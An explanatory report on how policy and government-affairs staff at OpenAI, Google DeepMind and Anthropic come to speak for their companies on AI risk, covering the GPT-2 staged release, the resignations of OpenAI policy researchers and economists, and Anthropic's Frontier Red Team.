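# Policy and Government-Affairs Staff in AI Companies: Who Speaks for the Company on Risk

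## What policy staff do in AI companies and how they come to speak on risk

Policy staff in AI companies deal with governments, legislation and public argument, or research how society should govern AI. They work at frontier developers such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), which train some of the most capable AI models. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The employees who run the tests are often not the ones who describe the results to a regulator or a legislative committee.

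Dividing the work this way helps because a biologist who has measured what a model can do may not know which official could act on the measurement. But it can also leave a company's public position on a danger to people who did not measure it and do not answer to anyone who did.

### Three groups of staff

Technical safety staff test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and build safeguards. At OpenAI, much of this work has belonged to a team called Preparedness. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, an OpenAI job posting, gives the team the task of maintaining the Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a set of published rules on which model abilities require which safeguards. OpenAI also sought a research engineer for the team to own the "scientific validity" of its tests and supply material for the system card, the report on tests and risks that a company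 publishes with a model. On this description, a good technical employee designs tests that measure what they are meant to measure and keep working on the next model. That employee also knows what summaries tend to omit, such as how many people took part and what the test left out.

These employees report to research management. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). Chen argued that the change gives safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says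 the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Policy researchers, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety and Governance team, study how institutions should govern AI and how AI affects society. In a 2024 posting, Google DeepMind listed political science, economics, history and technical AI safety among the team's fields and said the team helps build Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The team's director, Allan Dafoe, was a Yale professor who worked on peace between great powers and later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. People with this background build their reputations largely on published work, so they lose a lot when a company limits what they can publish. Miles Brundage led an OpenAI team that worked to prepare the company and society for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people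 across most kinds of work. He resigned in October 2024 and wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, Fortune (2024) reported.

Global affairs, which some companies call public policy or government affairs, is the department that deals with governments, legislation and public argument. Its staff know legislators, procedure and the press. At OpenAI they work under Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, a political strategist from the Clinton White House who later helped the cryptocurrency industry set up its campaign fund. Unlike test engineers, they can be assessed by their influence on legislation. Axios reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI "has so far successfully influenced California and New York's AI transparency laws".

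Job titles are a poor guide to which department someone works in. Anthropic describes its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as a technical research team within its Policy organisation. Its "product policy" managers, who review product launches for possible misuse, belong to the Safeguards team and work with the public-policy department. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* post calls for someone who can make "nebulous policy problems" measurable, but it is in the technical Safety Systems department.

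### OpenAI's hiring in 2026

OpenAI's job posting *Head of Trust & Safety Affairs* (2026), dated 5 February, describes in unusual detail a global-affairs job that touches on risk. The person in this job reports to the vice president for global policy. Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom, took that vice president position in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026).

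The subjects are privacy, data security, child safety, mental health, elections and "other emerging issues". The list does not include weapons or loss of control over AI. OpenAI wants the holder to develop "narrative pillars, proof points, and content roadmaps", contribute to executives' talking points and op-eds, run the response when something goes wrong, and set up systems for "narrative and message discipline". It also wants the holder to explain safety measures and "red-teaming insights" to the public (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). OpenAI asks for at least twelve years in communications and policy but does not ask for scientific training.

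OpenAI repeatedly asks for accuracy, warns against "over-promising" and tells the holder to work closely with the privacy, security and safety teams, so it would be unfair to call the job spin. It does not say whether those teams can correct or stop a text, or whose approval is required in the "approval workflows" the holder is to establish.

OpenAI's *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026), posted on 27 May, describes a more junior post in the same department, with AI safety as a central part of the work. Candidates must understand risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The holder must make sure the technical teams' perspectives appear in OpenAI's "policy agenda and advocacy". OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* describes a matching duty on the technical side, where the person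 in charge of the tests should make sure that results "directly inform launch decisions, policy choices, and safety cases" (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). Neither posting specifies whose view prevails when policy and technical staff disagree.

In September 2026 OpenAI added three people to work on state policy, Axios reported. Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then led Amazon's public-policy work in New York. Her father is Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, managed public policy at Meta and once worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. Thomas MacLellan will lead state cyber defence policy after more than twenty years in the field, including at the security companies Symantec and Palo Alto Networks.

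MacLellan knows one of the dangers at first hand. Schumer and Harvill-Childs can get state lawmakers to listen to them, which Lehane's plan requires. Under the plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", several large states adopt similar rules, and those rules become a national standard in practice while Congress fails to pass one. A state senator in Albany or Atlanta who wants to know how dangerous OpenAI's models are may well ask one of these hires first.

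### Why risk questions reach them

Policy staff gain a claim to speak on risk partly by drafting frameworks. A frontier safety framework contains promises as well as technical thresholds, and the company needs someone who can foresee how a regulator or a court will read those promises. Whoever writes the sentence linking a test result to a safeguard also helps decide which results matter. Policy staff may also have a say over particular launches. At OpenAI, the *Program Manager, Safety* role involves combining contributions from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff into the safety review of each new model.

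The second activity is briefing officials. Officials who hear of a worrying test result want to know what the company will do and what the government could do, and the tester cannot answer either question alone. The third activity is publishing assessments. Technical staff produce the numbers, but other people may choose the summary, headline and release date.

Policy staff help technical staff get their findings to officials, which matters because a finding protects nobody if it stays in an internal document. They know whom to call and when a committee will vote. They know that a word such as "significant" may have a legal meaning that no engineer intended, and they can condense forty pages of method into one page that an official will finish.

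The drawback is that officials can rarely check the translation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses this weakness as regulatory capture, in which special interests bend state action to their own ends. It argues that policymakers know they lack expertise and ask those who have it, but the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested". If an official receives a slanted summary, the tester who could point that out may be absent or bound by confidentiality.

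Legislation can also cause tension. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. A former employee told Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, that the policy department had gone "too far off leash" and was attacking bills that people in the company supported. Some employees signed an open letter in favour of the bill, and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had told staff that they were free to sign. OpenAI says that it opposed the bill before Lehane took over policy, and that it relies on "technical input" to form its positions. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can listen to its researchers and then overrule them. Support for a bill is also a political judgement, so overruling researchers on a bill does not necessarily mean suppressing their findings.

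### Bridging and buffering

Management researchers Meznar and Nigh (1995), in *Buffer or Bridge*, divided the work of corporate political departments into bridging and buffering. Bridging changes the firm to meet outside demands, for example by rewriting a product because regulators object to it. Buffering, which includes lobbying against a rule, shields the firm from those demands. Mellahi, Frynas, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Nonmarket Strategy Literature*, quote a description of buffering as "trying to keep the environment from interfering with internal operations" and trying to influence that environment.

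Meznar and Nigh analyzed 1993 data from 110 large, publicly held American corporations using a form of path analysis, which estimates links between qualities that questionnaires measure only indirectly. Firms buffered more when their environment was more uncertain and when they had more power. They bridged more when their environment was more uncertain and when their top managers' philosophy was oriented toward the wider institutions of society. A powerful company in an uncertain field therefore has reason to do both, and the growth of its policy department does not show which it does more.

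Johnson and Meznar (2005), in *Public affairs perceptions and practices*, surveyed 74 of the firms again in 2003 and compared the answers with those from 1993. Public-affairs officers estimated that their firms had achieved about 60 per cent of their political objectives in 1993 and 64 per cent in 2003, a difference that could be due to chance. Of six tactics, only public relations campaigns had clearly increased, from 2.3 to 2.9 on a five-point scale of activity. As Johnson and Meznar acknowledge, the officers rated themselves throughout. The performance questions covered only the firm's aims and its standing against other firms, so a department could score well while giving legislators a misleading account of a hazard.

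In a later study, *Understanding two paradigms of public relations strategies*, Kim surveyed communication managers at 105 organisations in South Korea and linked bridging to better ethical performance and crisis management. Here too, the managers themselves judged the outcomes.

OpenAI describes its global affairs department as a bridge that brings "external insights" into the company and shares what the company learns with outsiders (*Head of U.S. State Policy and Partnerships*, 2026). "Reverse federalism", by contrast, is largely buffering in Meznar and Nigh's sense, because it is an attempt to shape the rules, even if OpenAI must then obey them.

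### Strengthening and displacing a finding

Bridging and buffering describe how a firm deals with the outside world, but leave out what happens inside the firm to the people who hold the evidence. A lobbyist who is buffering may report a test result accurately while arguing against a bill. A company that is bridging may try to please a regulator by announcing a safeguard that its own engineers consider useless.

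Two other terms cover the internal side. Policy staff *strengthen* safety work when they bring a technical finding to people who can act on it, with its substance intact and its authors able to correct it. They *displace* it when they make a statement or decision on a technical risk without those who hold the evidence, or against their view. Four questions help to tell which has happened:

1. Who held the evidence? This means the people who ran the test or know its weaknesses, who may work in any department.
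2. Who drafted the statement?
3. Who could change or block it? Being invited to comment is much weaker than being able to stop publication.
4. What happened as a result? A faithful briefing that leads to no action has still informed someone, while a distorted one may decide a vote.

Public evidence is often enough to answer only some of these questions, and the case then remains undetermined. Neither suspicion of a company nor its good reputation is a substitute for the missing evidence.

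### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a new model on forty volunteers with no training in biology. Half use the model and half use a search engine to answer written questions about making a weapon. The group with the model does somewhat better, but the difference could be luck because the groups are so small, and nobody has tested laboratory work. The testers write a one-sentence conclusion, which then passes through three more documents.

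| Document | Wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | "We cannot rule out that the model helps a novice build a weapon." | The original finding |
| System card | "We found no conclusive evidence that the model helps a novice build a weapon." | The doubt now counts in the model's favour |
| Briefing for officials | "Our tests found that the model does not help novices build weapons." | An unclear result becomes a negative one |
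| Testimony on a bill | "Our testing shows that our models are safe, so outside audits are unnecessary." | One model and one danger become all models and all dangers, and a legal conclusion appears |

The system card is the hardest to fault, because its sentence is true and fits the same data as the testers' sentence. But its wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is dangerous, whereas the testers put it on showing that the model is safe. A reader of the card therefore has no reason to ask for a larger trial. The briefing goes further and is false, because a test too small to detect an effect does not show that there is none. The testimony omits the volunteers, the lack of laboratory work and the word "novice", and in it the company uses the result to oppose a rule that would let outsiders repeat the test.

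A policy employee could have shortened the finding honestly, in words any committee would understand: "Our testers do not yet know whether this model would help an amateur make a weapon. We would learn more from a larger trial." Bringing the lead tester to the meeting would strengthen the briefing, because officials could ask how large the trial should be.

Staff can also distort a result by overstating the risk. "The model can help an amateur build a weapon" misreports the same result, and a company might find that version convenient when supporting a bill that would burden its competitors.

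The wording alone does not show whether the testers were displaced. If they read the system card, could have blocked it and judged its sentence fair, they were not displaced, although outsiders may still think the sentence poor. The testers were displaced if a communications manager changed the sentence to that same wording after they had signed off.

### Limits of the evidence

Few outsiders see the drafts, comments and approvals that would answer the second and third questions. Most public information comes from job postings, leaks, departing employees and company statements. A job posting shows what the company wanted from the role when it advertised, but the actual work may differ.

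Former employees know more, but they are not a random sample, because people content with how the company handles their findings have little reason to resign in public. Many also speak anonymously. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people about Lehane, many of whom asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, and concedes that it is often hard to know what part he played in a given tactic. OpenAI did not make him available for an interview. Some accounts are also second-hand. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeats what unnamed insiders told WIRED about an economist's departure, and includes the company's defence of its research.

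Company replies, by contrast, come from a named person but tend to be general. When Lapowsky asked about the researchers who had left, OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, praised the economic team's "rigorous analysis" and declined to discuss individual departures. The company may have had a legitimate reason to decline, since employers owe former staff some privacy. But Bourgeois did not say who decided what those researchers could publish.

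## OpenAI's policy researchers, from GPT-2 to the economists who resigned

The researchers whose departures Bourgeois would not discuss were economists. Their team came out of a policy-research group that helped decide in 2019 how OpenAI would publish its language model GPT-2. Members of that group signed the announcement alongside the engineers who built the model. Six years later, the economists' chief reported to the head of global affairs, and one economist resigned after writing that the team was torn between research and advocacy.

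### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English, although it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, but OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

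*Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use OpenAI's model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or automate spam and phishing. The common worry was scale, because a person could already write a fake news story but could not write ten thousand in an afternoon. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. By withholding the full version, it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

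Seven people signed the post. They included Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who had built the model, and Jack Clark, the policy director, and Miles Brundage, then a research scientist on the policy team. Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell explained the reasoning on a panel that VentureBeat covered. They said they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones.

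In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish a family of models from smallest to largest, pausing after each to see what people did with it.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | Published or shared at the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of the models' output; larger versions shared with outside partners |
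| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report; a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

(OpenAI's earliest posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models.)

Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are on other people's computers, so any study of the risk has to come before release. OpenAI therefore let selected partners examine the larger models while the public had only the smaller ones. For the May decision, it weighed how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would build an equivalent, what uses it had seen, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the first release but much less risky than the full model, and thought many other groups could already build an equivalent.

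Deciding how long each pause should last is harder. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later review of ways to publish AI models, notes that there is no standard interval and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A pause also depends on keeping the model from leaking. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later.

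### What the partners found

Four universities and institutes worked with OpenAI. The policy team presented the early results in August in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and the company published summaries with the last two releases.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers found articles written by GPT-2 credible. OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group did, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better samples, because a real disinformation campaign would do the same. The figure would probably be lower without that selection.

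Cornell researchers later compared the sizes. On a ten-point scale of credibility, readers gave the 355-million version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model, so the measurement clearly informed that decision. Its role in the August decision is less clear, because OpenAI said then that the Cornell results made it more cautious in general, but released the 774-million version anyway.

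Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at the University of Oregon studied GPT-2's biases, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had retrained the model.

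Recognising the text was difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of text from the full model, and the company thought a working system might need 99.9 per cent accuracy or better. Suppose a social network checks a million posts, of which a model wrote 10,000. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of post catches 9,500 of the model's posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so more than four in five flags are wrong. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it wrongly flags only 990.

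OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know of every threat. People had meanwhile built tools on GPT-2 to complete computer code, help with grammar and answer medical questions, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

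The lack of observed misuse does not show whether the caution was needed. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing. The delay may have worked, since the public did not have the strongest version until November. Or some people may have abused it without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI could not tell which was true after nine months of watching, although its partners' work did replace some of February's guesses with numbers.

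### The critics of 2019

Much of the criticism concerned evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks and nothing like a rigorous risk assessment. EFF was right about the February post, which had a table of ten benchmark results but no measurement of misuse. It wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model to study the dangers themselves. The partnerships that began in May partly met this request, but only for partners OpenAI had chosen.

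Other critics thought withholding the model hurt the wrong people. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, called the decision counterproductive on the panel with Askell and Brundage. Anandkumar argued that malicious groups could replicate the model, while students and researchers with the fewest resources could not. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, replicated it and published an open version by the end of August. Cohen argued that models like GPT-2 are the best tools for spotting text written by GPT-2, so withholding them slows defenders.

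Some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown a demonstration version to selected news outlets but withheld the model from researchers, and warning that a model is dangerously good also advertises it. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, approved of a gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient, an online magazine, published an appeal titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that before releasing a model, developers should consider how people may misuse it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it set a precedent later projects could follow.

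In May, the company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had each followed OpenAI's lead and decided to hold back their largest models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site fast.ai, argued for releasing the model but agreed with OpenAI's supporters that judging misuse takes people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields. That is the usual argument for employing policy researchers alongside engineers.

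### Outside testing and the first system cards

The 2019 partnerships, in which outsiders examined a model before its public release, resemble what AI companies now call external red teaming. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits the policy-research teams he led with "starting our external red teaming program and driving the first several OpenAI system cards". He does not name the models, but the claim almost certainly covers the card for 2023's GPT-4, because it is the oldest of the four that OpenAI lists in a later account of its safety methods.

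Brundage says this is his own view of his teams. If he is right, policy researchers began the practice of publishing test results with new models, and technical staff later took it over. The two groups also shared the work on dangerous capabilities. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 to set up safety rules for outside developers using its models, later moved to Brundage's team and worked on tests for those capabilities. Campbell also worked on rules for AI agents and on whether AI systems could be sentient.

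### AGI Readiness and its dissolution

By 2024 Brundage was senior adviser for AGI (artificial general intelligence) readiness, and the team was also called AGI Readiness. He advised the company's executives and board. He used "readiness" to mean both OpenAI's ability to look after increasingly powerful systems and the world's ability to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. When he left, he said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the rest of the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he said that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

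OpenAI dissolved the team when Brundage left in October 2024. Its economists, whom Pamela Mishkin had led, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Josh Achiam was building. The remaining staff joined other teams, and Fortune noted that Brundage did not say which.

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, because people are right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He also wanted more freedom to publish, because OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him.

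Brundage thought some limits on what researchers publish were reasonable. Companies review their researchers' work for many reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or catching errors, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules. But he had not always agreed with how the company applied them, and he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He did not write that OpenAI had suppressed a particular finding, and his complaint was narrower than some headlines and summaries suggest.

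Publishing had caused friction at OpenAI before. According to Fortune, Sam Altman, the chief executive, rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, in 2023 for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was not an employee, so a rule on staff publications would not explain the rebuke.

Campbell left some weeks after Brundage and told colleagues on Slack that, with him gone and the team dissolved, she could no longer see a place for her work at the company. She was glad that OpenAI had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", but some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. She did not accuse anyone of blocking her papers, though she advised colleagues to "say true things even if they are inconvenient or hard to face."

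An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC, in a statement carried by NBC DFW, that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry and expected to learn from it. This is consistent with Brundage's own view that some policy research is better done elsewhere, but the statement gives no reason why the team had to end when he left. Campbell's message suggests what the company lost by ending it, since researchers offered jobs in other departments may find that nobody there wants their research.

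### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI reinterpreted the 2019 release of GPT-2 in a statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to imagine AGI arriving in one jump, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress is "discontinuous" in this way, developers can learn little about a dangerous future system from weaker ones. They can only practice for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had approached GPT-2 this way.

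OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, developers learn from each system how to handle the next, so they should release each one, watch how people use it and adjust. The company calls this iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Brundage objected within days in posts on X, which Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage praised most of the document but wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said that none of this had rested on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

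The reason for OpenAI's caution in 2019 affects how it should treat new models. If the company was cautious because of a theory it has since dropped, that reason no longer applies. If it was cautious because nobody had yet measured how people might misuse the model, the same reason applies to every new model with unmeasured abilities. Brundage feared that the document set a burden of proof that requires "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before a company acts, and otherwise lets it keep shipping. The system card in the invented example of the forty volunteers shifted the burden in the same direction.

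OpenAI's 2019 statements fit Brundage's account of the motive better. The February post is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and does not mention a sudden leap to AGI. In it, OpenAI quotes its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to say that safety and security concerns will reduce what it publishes, and adds that it expects such concerns to "grow over time". That is closer to expecting gradual progress than a sudden leap. According to the May update, OpenAI staged the release so that people could assess the models, discuss them and evaluate the effects after each stage, which is nearly what the company now means by iterative deployment.

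Brundage overstated his case in one respect. In February, OpenAI had not planned the stages. It wrote only that it was not releasing the trained model, and MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revised stance. Clark gave some support to OpenAI's idea of a rehearsal when he told the magazine in August 2019 that anyone who succeeds in building AGI will need "a huge amount of historical examples" of handling risky research, and that OpenAI was producing one. But people rehearse for gradual dangers as well as sudden ones, so Clark's remark does not show that OpenAI expected a jump.

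In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi defended the 2019 decision on different grounds. He argued that iterative deployment is safest when the developer can switch the model off if something goes wrong, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had released the full model immediately, as its critics wanted. He wrote that the fears look silly now, "but that's hindsight". He also quoted the disputed passage as "didn't release the model", while OpenAI's page now reads "initially didn't release". If OpenAI added "initially" after publication, it conceded a small part of Brundage's point.

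Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, conditions that may not hold for OpenAI's systems. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a frequent critic of the company, said the document felt like "marketing". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

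The 2025 document is unsigned. By the time it appeared, at least five of the seven people who signed the February 2019 post had left: Brundage, co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic. OpenAI has not said whether it consulted anyone who worked on the GPT-2 decision.

### The economists

The economists had worked with Chatterji for about a year when their dispute became public. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's potential harm to the economy, and that at least two members of the team had left in recent months. According to Wired, Chatterji reported to Lehane, the head of global affairs.

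One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to Wired's sources, as reported by eWeek.

The words attributed to Cunningham are milder than some outlets suggested. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* has an accusation in its headline that does not appear in those words. A tension between research and advocacy might mean that managers stopped papers, that they asked for more work on cheerful topics, or that the economists spent their days preparing material for speeches. Only the first is censorship, though any of them could drive out a researcher who wanted to publish.

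After Cunningham's departure, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a Slack memo that Wired obtained. Kwon denied that OpenAI should avoid "hard subjects". He argued that because OpenAI is the leading company putting AI into the world, as well as a research institution, people expect it to take responsibility for the results. He said it should therefore build solutions as well as point out problems.

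OpenAI also told Wired in a statement that it had hired its first chief economist in 2024 and had since widened the scope of its economic research. It said the team does rigorous analysis to help the company, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI and how AI is changing the economy, including where benefits are appearing and where disruption may follow.

Kwon's position is reasonable if it means that OpenAI should publish a worrying result and then work on the problem. It is much less reasonable if OpenAI must have a solution to offer before it publishes. If the economists found that firms using ChatGPT had stopped hiring junior accountants, OpenAI would have no remedy, and one might take years of legislation and retraining. Waiting for solutions would most delay findings about the hardest problems, which governments need earliest. Neither the memo nor the statement makes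 clear which rule OpenAI applies or who decides when a paper is ready.

### What the team has published since

OpenAI Economic Research, as the team is now called, has kept publishing. In April 2026 it sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, into those that face automation, those that AI will reorganise, those that may grow and those that will change little. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which presents the method, mainly argues that an AI able to do a job's tasks will not necessarily eliminate the job. Customers may want a human, an institution may need an accountable person, or the work may require someone to be physically present. Demand may also rise as prices fall. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a will, and more than twice as many people then order one, lawyers will spend more hours on wills than before.

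*Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity*, OpenAI's version for the European Union, followed in June. It places about 14 per cent of EU jobs in the group with relatively high near-term potential for automation, 12 per cent in the group that may grow and 47 per cent in the group with no immediate change, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *OPenAI首席经济学家：欧洲就业问题没有“一刀切”答案* (2026). That leaves about 27 per cent for reorganisation.

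Chatterji presented the European findings at an event in Brussels and said that each member state would need its own plan. At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, he told central bankers that a task's exposure to AI does not mean that AI will replace the worker, and that the predicted fall in software jobs had not happened. 杨 reported the speech under the headline *AI会带来失业？OpenAI经济学家：不会！* ("Will AI cause unemployment? OpenAI's economist: No!"). Chatterji was more careful than the headline, since he also warned against blind optimism.

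Three further publications came in the autumn of 2026:

- In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) described people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupations.
- In October, the team released data on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) invites outside researchers to combine it with other economic figures.
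- In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

The 14 per cent figure suggests that OpenAI does publish some unwelcome findings about jobs. The October data matter even more, because outside economists can publish anything bad they find in them without OpenAI's permission, though OpenAI chose what to release.

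However, the prominent conclusions are mostly reassuring. The April post has a section headed "Early evidence does not show a simple displacement pattern", and the September one is about workers expanding their jobs. These conclusions may be correct, but they are also what a company selling AI would like lawmakers to believe, and no one can tell from the published papers what the unpublished ones contained. OpenAI filed the April, June and September posts on its website under Global Affairs and the October data under Research. These categories suggest which audience the company had in mind, though they don't show who edited the texts.

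### From 2019 to 2025

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Economic research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the evidence? | The engineers, the policy researchers and four outside partners | The economists |
| Who drafted the statement? | Engineers and policy researchers together, under their own names | The economists wrote the research; who edited it is unknown |
| Who could change or block it? | Not public, but people from both groups signed | Not public; unnamed sources describe growing reluctance to publish bad news |
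| What happened as a result? | Four releases, outside studies, testimony to Congress in June 2019 | At least two departures; the team continued to publish |

In 2019 policy researchers strengthened the technical work by bringing in people who could measure what the engineers only suspected. The engineers co-wrote the text, so they could correct it. The evidence on the economists is too thin to conclude that displacement occurred. Showing that would require a specific paper that OpenAI delayed or altered against its authors' wishes, and nobody has publicly named one.

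The GPT-2 episode in 2019 is a poor test of how free OpenAI's researchers were, because a warning that the model was too dangerous to release brought the company attention and implied that the model was impressive. The economists' subject was different, since legislators could use a finding that ChatGPT puts people out of work as a reason to tax or restrict it. Researchers may have had the same freedom in both years and noticed its limits only when they had something unwelcome to publish.

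The reporting line changed less than it appears. Policy researchers already worked under a policy director in 2019, and Clark spoke to the press about their work, as Lehane's department does now. But Clark signed the research announcement himself, and the group later had its own head, who advised the executives and the board directly. The economists lost that position when they moved. They gained better access to officials, and Chatterji's appearances in Brussels and Sintra show how useful that can be. However, the department that can present their findings to central bankers also has a stake in what those findings are.

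OpenAI's policy researchers probably became less free to publish, judging by Brundage's signed account and what unnamed sources told Wired a year later. Lehane's department cannot be the whole explanation, because Brundage already found the constraints too tight when the economists were still on his team. He blamed OpenAI's fame and the number of people who reviewed its output, both of which have grown since.

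## Anthropic's testing team and its place beside the policy department

At OpenAI, economists ended up under the head of global affairs. More unusually, Anthropic's policy department included the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities. Until March 2026, Jack Clark led both that team and the company's dealings with legislators. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had earlier signed the GPT-2 announcement as OpenAI's policy director. Anthropic has since given the legislative work to someone else, but Clark still leads the testers.

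### What the Frontier Red Team tests

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for things Claude can do that people could use to cause harm. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, reported that it had about 15 researchers, who studied misuse in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. An ordinary corporate red team simulates attacks to protect the company's own computers. Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, told Goldman that its job is to protect society from the company's products. His researchers also try to work out what next year's model will be able to do that today's cannot.

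SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes a project in which the team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws. The team then tested whether Claude could work out on its own how to exploit them. The search helps the browser's maintainers, and the exploit test measures what a criminal would gain from the same model.

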